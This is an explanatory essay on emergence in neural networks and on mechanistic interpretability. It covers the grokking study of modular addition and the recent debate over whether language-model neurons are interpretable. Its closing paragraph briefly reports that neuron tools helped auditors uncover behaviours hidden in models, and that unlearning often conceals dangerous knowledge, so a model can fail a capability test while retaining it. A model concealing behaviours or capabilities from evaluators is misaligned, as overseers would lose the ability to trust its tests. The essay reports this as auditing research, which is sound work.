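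In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues judged the evidence for emergence in language models provocative but incomplete. Claims based on sudden jumps, or on abilities that developers did not train for, rest on the assumptions that smaller models lack the ability and that the large model isn't relying on memorised text. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has conclusively verified these assumptions. They were more impressed by claims about internal models of the world, but found only weak evidence that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board produced its legal moves. They were more persuaded by an unpublished study of image networks, in which performance changed at the same point as the statistical structure of the weights.

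They also deny that language models have shown emergent intelligence, which they define as solving many problems with a few reusable ideas. They compare the models to calculators, which are capable without being intelligent. AI models now produce new results on open mathematical problems, so the comparison has become a poor guide to what models can do. It may still be right about how they do it, because a correct proof doesn't show whether the network that found it used a few general ideas or an enormous number of special ones. Researchers have to examine the network's internal workings to find out.

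### How a network learned to add on a clock

In one small network, researchers were able to explain an ability rather than just label it emergent. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 equals 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

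They trained a transformer with one layer and more than 200,000 weights on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network had memorised them but was useless on the others. It stayed that way until around 10,000 passes, when it quickly became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Anyone watching only the test score would have seen a long flat line and then a sudden jump.

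By examining the weights, Nanda's team found that the network had come to treat numbers as angles. It turns a number $a$ into the cosine and sine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that fixes how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. It then combines the two inputs in the way that school trigonometry prescribes:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

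A similar formula gives the sine. Finally, the network gives every possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly a weighted sum of cosines:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. One value of $k$ would not separate the answers well. With $k = 14$ alone, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 1, but the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all have equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4, because the cosines all equal 1 at the right answer and mostly cancel out elsewhere.

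The team tested this account in the network itself. The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The network's loss on new sums fell when they removed what the formula left out, and rose a lot when they removed any one of the five frequencies.

Knowing the method also let them see what had happened during the long flat stretch. They removed the five frequencies from copies of the network saved during training. In the early copies, this did little harm on the training sums, because the network was relying on memorised answers. The harm then grew steadily over thousands of passes while the test score barely moved. When they kept only the five frequencies, the loss began to fall before the ordinary test loss did. So the network had built its method gradually, alongside the memorised answers. The test score jumped late, as weight decay, a training rule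 that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers.

This is the kind of statement Yudkowsky allows, in which an ability emerges from something specific. It also appears to meet the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, since five whole numbers and some trigonometry do most of the predictive work of 200,000 weights. (By Chalmers's broader definition, the trigonometry was emergent but the addition was not, because addition was what the designers wanted.)

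However, this explanation came after the fact. Nanda and his colleagues could define their measures only after finding the five frequencies in the trained network, and another training run may produce different ones. Someone watching such a network for the first time would not know what to measure. Modular addition also has one exact rule and a complete list of possible questions, so explanations of it are far easier to check than explanations of story writing.

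### Reading the neurons of language models

Language models are much harder to explain in this way, and for several years researchers doubted that their individual units, or neurons, meant anything. One neuron in an early image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, called superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to split a model's activity into cleaner "features".

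Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how early success on a 512-neuron model gave way to disappointment by 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to God.

Researchers have since returned to the neurons themselves. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with the features from an autoencoder. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata goes much further, arguing that researchers, including himself, had misread the early evidence for superposition. He thinks that the cat-and-car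 neuron simply detects V shapes, and that other neurons start by detecting one thing and come to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

According to thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata's figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He adds that calling a neuron a mixture of meanings is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

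That is close to what Chalmers wrote about emergence, but here one can test it by looking for a better description. But a loose enough description fits anything. Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata is too generous in deciding that a neuron has one meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. A good test is whether the description predicts when the neuron will fire on new text. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), includes such tests and finds the neurons predictable from short descriptions.

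Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The tools have improved a great deal, but thezvi warns that the 1.7% figure is not directly comparable with the 90% in Qwen.

In November, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme independently supported part of the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely both in text about the Gospels and in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The mixture looks arbitrary only if the neuron's effect on the output is ignored. In the cases they sampled,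 neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Knowing what individual neurons mean is not enough to explain an ability. Ten-word descriptions of every neuron in GPT-2 XL would total about three million words and still leave out how the neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them have some recognisable connection with the fact. Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with a neuron for socks.

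The number of neurons involved also grows with the model. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model they were testing, and its loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. An explanation of one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is easier to interpret. By the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, researchers now have promising units for describing language models, but they don't have a short description of most abilities in those units.

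The alphabet already has some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons chosen for their meaning detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead. If so, a model can fail a test of an ability while its weights still contain much of what the ability requires.
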